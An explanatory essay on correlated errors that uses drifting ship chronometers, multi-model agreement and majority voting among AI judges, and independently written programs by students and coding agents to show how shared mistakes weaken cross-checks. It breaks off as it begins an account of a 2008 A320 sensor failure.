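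Comparing the clocks would have shown that something had changed, because some sped up more than others, but it would have made the wrong clock look faulty. The Earnshaw chronometer in the last row stayed closest to its shore rate, so it would have seemed to lose about five seconds a day compared with the others. Fisher could tell what had happened from the moon's position, which doesn't depend on anything aboard a ship.

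He ruled out the ships' motion as the cause, since the clocks had also gained while the ships were stuck in ice. Temperature records taken every two hours showed no connection with the changes. He concluded that the iron in the ships had become magnetic and was acting on the steel in each chronometer's balance, the wheel that swings back and forth to keep time. Two watches and two chronometers usually ran faster when he held bar magnets close to them.

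The explanation caused considerable debate, according to the history *Magnetism and chronometers* (2008). Peter Barlow, who taught at the Royal Military Academy, tested it the following year by placing six chronometers near a large iron ball. He reports in *On the Effects Produced in the Rates of Chronometers* (1821) that the iron did change their rates, but it slowed five of the six, and by no more than about four seconds a day. One clock lost 3.6 seconds a day facing one way and gained half a second when he turned it through a right angle. The iron had no effect on a new balance that had no magnetism of its own.

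Barlow reasoned that iron affects only clocks with magnetised parts, and can speed them up or slow them down depending on how they are built and which way they face. Coleman's table fits Barlow's account better than it fits Fisher's, because it includes chronometers that slowed down at sea as well as many that sped up. Barlow thought Fisher's nine clocks were an anomaly with an unusual cause that he couldn't identify. Fisher's explanation for the shared error is doubtful, although the error itself is well documented.

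Temperature may explain one of the older cases that Fisher cited in support, in which John Harrison's timekeeper also ran fast on its trial voyage to Barbados in 1764. *Shadwell’s Manual for the Accurate Determination of Meridian Distances by Chronometer*, an article about the naval captain's book, puts the gain at 54 seconds over 156 days. Harrison had stated before the voyage how the rate would vary with temperature, and Shadwell calculated that, with this correction, the timekeeper had lost 15 seconds instead. Harvey showed in *Of the Effects of the Density of Air* (1824) that air density also affects chronometers. Chronometers in the same cabin share the same air and temperature, so they can go wrong together even if each comes from a different maker.

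## When two models agree, how often are both wrong?

Fisher's nine chronometers ran fast by different amounts, so comparing them would at least have revealed a problem. Comparing two models reveals no problem when both accept the same wrong answer. How often this false agreement happens depends on how often each model is wrong and how strongly their errors are correlated.

### Calculating the rate

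Take a set of claims that are all false. The first model wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the second a share *p*₂. If the errors are independent, both models accept a given false claim with probability *p*₁*p*₂. If they aren't, we also need the correlation between the errors, *ρ* (rho), which is 0 when the errors are independent and positive when they tend to fall on the same claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate as

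false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The formula follows from giving each model a score of 1 on every claim it wrongly accepts and 0 on the rest. The product of the two scores is 1 only if both models are wrong, so the average product is the rate of false agreement. That rate equals the product of the average scores, *p*₁*p*₂, plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation, *ρ*, times both standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so multiplying the two standard deviations gives the square root in the formula.

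If each model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*:

| Correlation | Both models wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |

The last column follows from the middle one. Out of 100 false claims, the first model accepts 10. With a correlation of 0.36, the second model also accepts 4.2 of those 10 and rejects the other 5.8, where the user sees a disagreement.

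False agreement cannot exceed the error rate of the better model. If one model is wrong on 10% of false claims and the other on 5%, independent errors produce 0.5% false agreement, and the most they can produce is 5%. At that maximum, the correlation between their errors is about 0.69 rather than 1, because the worse model also makes errors that the better one doesn't. Comparing their answers then exposes none of the better model's errors.

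A user usually wants to know what share of the claims that both models accept is false. That share also depends on how many of the claims are true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 claims are true, each model is wrong on 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36 for both kinds. Both models accept about 421 true claims and 21 false ones, so 4.8% of the claims they both accept are false. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims are true, with the same error rates and correlation, both accept about 84 true claims and 38 false ones, and the share rises to 31%.

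### How often models choose the same wrong answer

When a question has several options, two wrong models may still disagree, which warns the user. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often that warning is missing. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. Their data came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models:

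| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | mostly 10 |
| Same wrong answer if both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Rate if wrong models chose at random | 33% | 13% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs by hand and compared the models' deviations from their ratings. The deviations of two typical models correlated at about 0.65.

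Two models can easily share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting. The models can choose the same wrong option without having anything special in common, but a user who compares them still gets no warning of the error.

The leaderboard figures can also be used to estimate roughly how often an agreed answer is wrong. A typical pair of models on Helm gave the same answer, right or wrong, to about 69% of the questions. Gorbett and colleagues cite 9.2% as the share of questions on which a pair gave the same wrong answer, so about 13% of shared answers were wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed on about half of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 17.7%, so about a third of their shared answers were wrong. These are averages over many models from early 2025 or before,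 including weak ones.

More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Using a statistical model fitted to the Helm data, Kim and colleagues estimated that when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points on Helm but 7 on Hugging Face, where having the same basic architecture added 8. Some of the closest pairs had no known connection. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to almost all of them.

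*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Accurate models often agree even if their errors are independent, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracies. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

This may have causes other than the models acquiring the same misconceptions. A strong model makes few errors on easy questions, so most of its remaining errors are on hard ones, where other strong models fail too. Kim and colleagues add that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may tend to choose those. Finally, if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error, and this happens more often with good models.

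False agreement can become less common even as the correlation between models' errors rises. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of false claims with a correlation of 0.2, and their successors are each wrong on 10% with a correlation of 0.4. False agreement falls from 7.2% to 4.6% of false claims. But the second model becomes less useful as a check, because the share of the first model's errors that it exposes also falls, from 64% to 54%.

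Shared errors also distort the scores models give each other. Kim and colleagues used a strong model as the judge and treated its answers as the key. A wrong answer counted as right if the judge had made the same mistake, and a right answer counted as wrong if the judge had got the question wrong. Models weaker than the judge scored too high, and models stronger than it scored too low. Goel and colleagues had models judge written answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, scored against a key, the small Qwen model got 41% and Llama got 51%.

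### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues tested false agreement more directly. They gave 15 models whose weights are public the same true and false claims, and compared every pair. The models belonged to five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J) and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The claims came from five datasets:

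- Geometry of Truth has short factual statements, such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two."
- TruthfulQA pairs questions that invite common misconceptions with possible answers.
- RTE asks whether one statement follows from another.
- BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- IMDB asks whether a film review is positive or negative.

They measured each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the claim.

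Many of the models answered yes too often. Before any adjustment, the average pair of models jointly accepted 30% of the false claims. Gorbett and colleagues then raised the threshold for a yes until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, which reduced this share to 13–15%, depending on the type of probe. Pairs of probes jointly accepted about 9%. The probes did better only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those of the text answers.

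With the adjusted thresholds, when both models in the typical pair accepted a claim in their answers, the claim was false 8% to 37% of the time on RTE, BoolQ and IMDB. On Geometry of Truth, where the claims are simple, it was false less than 3% of the time. Agreement between two models can therefore be much stronger evidence on some tasks than on others.

A common precaution is to pair models from different families, in the hope that they fail in different ways. The study tested this with two types of probe. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe is a standard fitted classifier:

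| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for both types of probe, but false agreement fell by less than a point with mass-mean probes and rose slightly with logistic probes. This is partly because two families had only one model each, and those two models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both mixed and same-family pairs. Mixed pairs kept their advantage of about one point with mass-mean probes, but that advantage was no longer clear when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size.

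The formula shows why the benefit is small. These probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of the false claims, so many of their errors overlapped by chance, and correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement. Greater accuracy reduces both the chance overlap and the part due to correlation. For the two models in the example, each wrong on 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts false agreement from 4.2% to 3.3%. Reducing each error rate to 8% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 has the same effect.

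The pair with the lowest correlation can accept more false claims together than other pairs do. On Geometry of Truth, that pair jointly accepted 4.9% of the false claims, while the best pair accepted 0.6%. On BoolQ, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated models were also weaker, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of their lower correlation. Across all pairs and datasets, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to test a particular pair than to rely on which families its models come from.

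The results on families come from probes, but most users see only a model's text. Studies of models' answers also find that mixing families helps, by varying amounts. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models in the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. *FORUM* (2026), which tested models on finding the object described by a phrase in an image, reports 0.63 within families and 0.47 across them. If two models are each wrong on 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, their disagreement would reveal only 48% of each model's errors.

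*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. The formula for yes-or-no errors doesn't apply to these figures, because the forecasts are probabilities. Some of the correlation may come from events nobody could have foreseen. If two forecasters give something a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error, even if both reasoned well.

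### Asking about a claim and its opposite

All these measurements need an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test that can prove some shared errors without one. They put a claim and its opposite to both models separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger than 72. Exactly one of the two is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The number of pairs where this happens is a minimum for false agreement.

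In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them:

| Pairs of claims | What both models accept | Does the test count it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The true claim and the false one | Yes |
| 4 | Only the false claim | No |

The false agreement rate is 10%, and the test proves both models wrong in 6% of pairs. In the other 4%, each model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so the user sees the same pattern of answers as when both models are right. Two models that both took Sydney for the capital of Australia would accept that claim, reject its opposite and pass the test. The test also doesn't count cases in which one model accepts both claims and the other accepts only the false one, because the first model has contradicted itself but nothing in the answers shows that the second is wrong.

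The test works best on models that contradict themselves a lot. With the models' own thresholds for yes, it caught 71% to 98% of false agreements, depending on the dataset, largely because the models accepted so many claims, both true and false. After the adjustment for this tendency, it caught 30% to 78%. For mass-mean probes on BoolQ, it caught only 5%, and in 73% of the false agreements both probes had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. These probes had been trained on both claims in each pair, which made them more consistent. A more consistent model will generally pass this test more often, even if it is wrong just as often.

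The test gives no false positives as long as exactly one claim in each pair is true. A careless program might generate many pairs that break this rule, such as "the film is good" and "the film is bad", which could both be false. The test also gives only a minimum number of errors, with no useful maximum. If the models accept the same claim in 90 of 100 pairs, they could in principle be wrong on all 90, since swapping the true and false claims wouldn't change any of their answers.

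A user who can read the activations and has time to check some of the agreed claims can start with those that have the lowest probe confidence. Gorbett and colleagues ranked agreed claims by the confidence of the less confident probe. In the lowest-ranked tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of agreed claims chosen at random.

### Agreement as evidence of a right answer

Even models that share many errors disagree on some questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models that scored above 60% on two difficult multiple-choice tests. Pairs of them gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and to 17–32% on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Agreement between two models means more when they often disagree, as these pairs did.

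How much it means depends partly on how many ways there are to be wrong. Take two models that are each right 60% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.36. They are both right on 44.6% of questions and both wrong on 24.6%. The table shows how often an answer they agree on is right:

| Type of question | Same wrong answer if both are wrong | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 100% | 64% |
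| Four options, as on Helm | 60% | 75% |
| Open question, such as a calculation | 5% (assumed) | 97% |

When two models agree on a yes-or-no question, their answer is barely more likely to be right than the answer of one model with 60% accuracy. When they agree on the result of a long calculation, that is strong evidence that the result is right, because two faulty calculations rarely end in the same number.

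The results in *LLMs as a Jury* fit this pattern. When all four of its models agreed, their answer was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Across all questions, the panel's most common answer was right only 37% of the time on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro, so an answer all four models agreed on was still much more likely to be right.

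The GPQA figure may understate how often the models were right when they agreed. The four models agreed on about 26 of the 198 questions and were wrong on six, according to the answer key. In two of the six, they had given the right answer in a different format. In a third, they gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, and the answer in the key was the same quantity per gram. If these three count as right, the models were right 88% of the time when they agreed. At least one of the other three looks like a real shared error. All four models calculated that a particle would make 2,500 turns in an accelerator, apparently from the same mistaken assumption, and the answer in the key is 3,536.

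Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, is more sceptical. Most of his study concerns one model agreeing with itself. Fifty-three people on a graduate course put GPQA questions and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, to models in the GPT-4.1 series, 50 times each. A model's answers were more likely to be right when they were more consistent, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

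He also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

Each Claude model agreed with GPT-4.1 on between 22 and 29 of the questions. At least a third of the answers GPT-4.1 shared with Haiku or Sonnet were wrong, as were about a quarter of those it shared with Opus. These error rates are high, but GPT-4.1 alone was wrong about half the time on GPQA, and Opus alone about 40% of the time. Agreement between them was useful evidence that an answer was right, but not enough to accept it unchecked. The figures could easily be different on another set, since this one had 46 questions and some may have faulty answer keys.

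Some of the agreement in multiple-choice tests may arise because models favor the same positions in the list, regardless of the answers' content. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, chose option D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. A user can reduce such agreement by giving each model the options in a different order.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* scores one model's answer by how improbable a second model finds it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this score identified the wrong answer in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but the method worked even when the second model was no more capable than the first.

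Agreement is weaker evidence when the task calls for interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 items from maths tutoring sessions. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the classification that human reviewers had settled on. A user who saw only how well the models agreed with one another might have thought they were classifying the difficulties correctly.

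How the models came to agree also matters. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied groups of models that discussed medical questions until they reached a consensus. Their answer was wrong 13.4% of the time when they agreed at once and 58.2% of the time when they took until the fourth round. Harder questions probably take longer to settle, so the discussion itself may not have caused all of the extra errors. A user who saw only the final verdicts could not tell an immediate consensus from a late one.

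Ding concludes that agreement is better for deciding where to spend effort than for deciding what to believe. In a simulation, he stopped asking a model for more answers once the ones it had already given agreed. This reduced the number of answers by 60% but left the error rate unchanged, which was also 60%.

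## How much is a third vote worth when errors are shared?

Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and half of each model's errors have a common cause, such as a misconception in the training data of all three. Out of 1,000 questions, all three then give the same wrong answer on 50. On the other 950, each model makes another 50 errors, independently of the other two.

A majority vote gets all 50 of the shared questions wrong. It also gets about eight others wrong, where two or more models happen to be wrong together. That makes about 58 errors, or 5.8%, compared with 2.8% if all the errors were independent. Adding more models barely helps, since a vote of five models of this kind is still wrong on 5.1% of questions, and no number of them can bring that below 5%.

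The third model is still good at breaking ties. The first two models disagree on 95 questions instead of 180, and the third votes for the correct answer on 90 of them. Most of the remaining errors come from the 53 questions on which the first two agree on a wrong answer. The third model gives the same wrong answer on 50 of those and is outvoted on the other three.

Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right when models share errors. If errors were independent, an answer that all three models gave would be right 99.9% of the time. Here it is right 94% of the time, about the same as an answer that only two of them give. Sending every split decision to an arbiter would take 142 checks and find about seven of the vote's 58 errors.

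### Effective votes

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. The formula comes from survey research, where people who live close together tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from interviewing ten neighbours than ten strangers.

Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose *k* models have equally variable scores, with variance *σ*², and the correlation between any two of them is *φ* (phi), which is the same quantity as *ρ* in the formula for false agreement. The average of their scores then has a variance of *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)/*k*. The average of *n* independent votes has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. The two are equal when

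*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

If *φ* is 0, *n* equals *k* and every vote counts in full. If *φ* is 1, *n* is 1, because the models are wrong on exactly the same questions.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple applied this formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives:

| Number of judges | Effective votes |
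|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

At this correlation, a third judge adds about a quarter of a vote, and the next six together add half a vote. Choosing the right three judges matters more than adding a fourth or fifth. The best trio among the nine was worth 1.95 votes, nearly as much as an average group of five.

In the main dataset, MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI has the same task with different sentences, and in AlphaNLI the task is to choose which of two explanations fits a story better. Kohli used 1,000 items from each. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the task is to choose the better of two AI responses, and the test has its own answer key.

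| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted vote with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own pattern of mistakes but made them independently of the others. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one in the simulation. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

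Rewording the prompt or changing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly lowered the panel's effective votes, to 1.94, and its accuracy, to 69.2%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the vote's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Removing a judge often worked better than reweighting it. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, the vote's accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points.

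Some of these errors probably aren't real errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and on the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of people agreed with the panel. But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Several of the judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were already old when the paper appeared in 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. The figures also vary between panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.21 in another set of judges, and at that level three models are worth 2.1 votes instead of 1.7.

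For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sentence datasets. Kohli drew ten of the hundred labels for each item at random, so the estimate treats people as interchangeable and doesn't follow any actual group of ten.

### Why pairwise correlation isn't enough

The effective number of votes measures how much the average vote varies, not how often the majority is wrong. A panel worth fewer than two votes can therefore be more accurate than a single model, even though two independent votes are no more accurate than one. In the opening example, the correlation between two models' errors is 0.47, so the three models are worth about 1.5 votes, but their majority still cuts the error rate from 10% to 5.8%.

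It can even put two panels in the wrong order. Suppose three models have no misconception in common, but some questions are harder than others. On four-fifths of the questions each model is wrong 2.5% of the time, and on the other fifth each is wrong 40% of the time. Once we know whether a question is easy or hard, the models' errors are independent. Each model is again wrong 10% of the time overall:

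| | Independent errors | Shared misconception | Easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two models | 0 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Effective votes of three models | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% | 7.2% |

The third panel's errors are less correlated than the second's, and it has more effective votes, but its majority is wrong more often. Voting helps little on the hard questions, where it reduces the error rate only from 40% to 35%. In the second panel, the errors outside the shared 5% are scattered, so voting removes most of them.

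With two models, the error rates and the correlation determine how often both are wrong. With three or more, they don't. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives an example that we can lay out as two sets of four yes-or-no questions, each answered by models A, B and C:

| Question | Wrong in the first set | Wrong in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
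| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both sets, every model is wrong on two of the four questions, and every pair is wrong together on one. Independent errors would produce the same counts, so all the correlations are zero and the formula gives each panel three full votes. But the majority is right on only one question in the first set and on three in the second, a difference that no calculation from pairs alone can detect.

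### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen recommends measuring the *all-wrong rate*, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. On those questions, no method that chooses among the models' answers can be right. The accuracy of a plain vote, a weighted vote or a program that picks one model for each question therefore can't exceed one minus the all-wrong rate. The limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer, or to an arbiter who works out the answer separately.

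In the example with a shared misconception, the limit is 95% and the vote reaches 94.2%. With easy and hard questions, the limit is 98.7%, but the vote reaches only 92.8%. A low all-wrong rate therefore leaves room for improvement but doesn't guarantee that a vote will achieve it. In Chen's four-question example, the first set has an all-wrong rate of zero, but its vote is right only a quarter of the time.

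Chen tested 67 AI models on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Every model attempted 330 of the problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of those, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of AI models, but without a cause common to the whole group, predicted 2.3%. Because the observed rate rests on only 17 problems, its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

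This gap between prediction and result matters less for a user with three models. When Chen drew smaller groups at random, the prediction was exact for pairs and became steadily less accurate as the groups got larger. But any three of these 67 models are all wrong on at least 5.2% of the problems, because all 67 are wrong on that many.

Some of the 17 failures may come from the grading, which Chen acknowledges is sensitive to how the program extracts answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, answers that all four models shared on MATH-500 were right 99.5% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with all the models failing the same one problem in 20.

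The share of questions that every model gets wrong also depends on the question format. On 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, an expert-level science test, at least one of 52 models got each question right. Chen then removed the options from the same questions and had 18 models write their own answers, which a panel of five AI judges marked. All 18 models were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%.

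Part of this difference is luck. If 52 models guessed at random between four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, so the all-wrong rate would be close to zero. Having at least one correct answer can therefore mean very little on a multiple-choice test, but it is more informative when the models have to produce the answer themselves.

### The vote against the best model

A test of Colombian law shows how far a vote can fall short of its limit. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each:

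| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time. But when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their errors didn't cancel out.

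Majority voting beat the average model by almost ten points and did better than 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't help is true only in comparison with the best models. Correlated errors don't fully explain why the vote did worse than Gemini, because every model had one vote, including two that were right less than 60% of the time.

All 15 models missed the same five questions, partly because of problems with the questions themselves. One depended on a resolution whose text the models hadn't received, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. For the other two, the answer key gave an option such as "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose something more specific.

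Results for groups of three are similar. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's plain vote with its best member. The vote was on average ten percentage points worse on MMLU-Pro, the harder test, and two points worse on a mixture of easier tests. The trios combined models of very different ability, so two weak models often outvoted a strong one.

It is hard to remedy this by asking only the model best suited to each question. Chen trained a program to predict from a question's wording which of the 15 models would answer it correctly. The program scored 90.6% on the easier mixture, against 90.1% for the best single model. More elaborate programs did worse. When Chen gave GPT-5 mini a summary of every model's strengths and asked it to choose, it sent every question to the same model.

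These comparisons assume that the user knows which model is best, but learning that requires questions with known answers. A user who has none might pick a weak model, and a vote reduces that risk. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% and the panel scored 72.0%, a clear improvement on a judge chosen at random. This helps explain why earlier work was more favourable to panels. According to Kohli, a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of small, varied models beat single large judges on six datasets, but it compared the panels with the average judge, not the best one.

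Voting also does better when the models are about equally good. Chen selected six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and compared voting among them with voting among repeated answers from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers. By the formula, three votes are worth 1.6 independent votes when they come from different models and 1.2 when they come from the same model.

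When each group had three votes, the mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 points on average. The advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points across the 60 ways Chen divided the answers into samples. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance. So a user who can get three answers, and has three models of similar quality, should probably take one from each.

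### Programs written by different people

Software engineers hoped that voting could catch programming mistakes. Three copies of one program contain the same mistakes, so a vote among them catches only hardware faults. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. This works as well as predicted only if the teams make different mistakes.

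Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote their own version of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had checked thoroughly.

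Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 cases with two or more failures, a tenth of the actual number.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic, but sometimes differ at the limited precision the program used. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

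The students hadn't copied these mistakes from one another, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. The example with easy and hard questions works the same way.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting among programs may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. They note that their result applies to one small program. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of these critics had misdescribed the experiment.

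### The same program written by AI

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI models as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 preliminary tests and were then run on a million more.

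Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. In 429 cases, at least two programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many pairs failed on exactly the same cases, even though different tools had written them in different languages.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle around them has the longest side as its diameter. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger, and wrongly reported that the points didn't fit.

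Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible trio of the 48 programs, 17,296 trios in all:

| | Single programs | Trios |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million cases | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They regard this as strong evidence that voting is useful, and the average does fall by two-thirds. But much of that fall comes from one program, the one that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

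Suppose 18 of the 48 programs share a fault that makes them all fail on the same 419 cases. Then 5,406 of the trios contain at least two of these programs, so their majority vote also fails on all 419. That averages 130.96 failures per trio across all the trios. Ron and colleagues report an average of 130.99, so almost every failure that remained after the vote fits this pattern.

On these figures, a randomly chosen program has a 37.5% chance of containing the shared fault, and the fault wins the vote in 31.3% of random trios. Adding a third program protects well against one unusually bad program but very little against a mistake that many programs share. Here too, the best choice would have been a single source, OpenAI's Codex. None of its 11 programs that passed the preliminary tests ever failed, but nobody could have known that before running the million cases.

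### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

On an aircraft with three sensors, two that share a fault can outvote the one that works. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, for a check flight. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the French accident investigators, BEA, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and stayed stuck for the rest of the flight.

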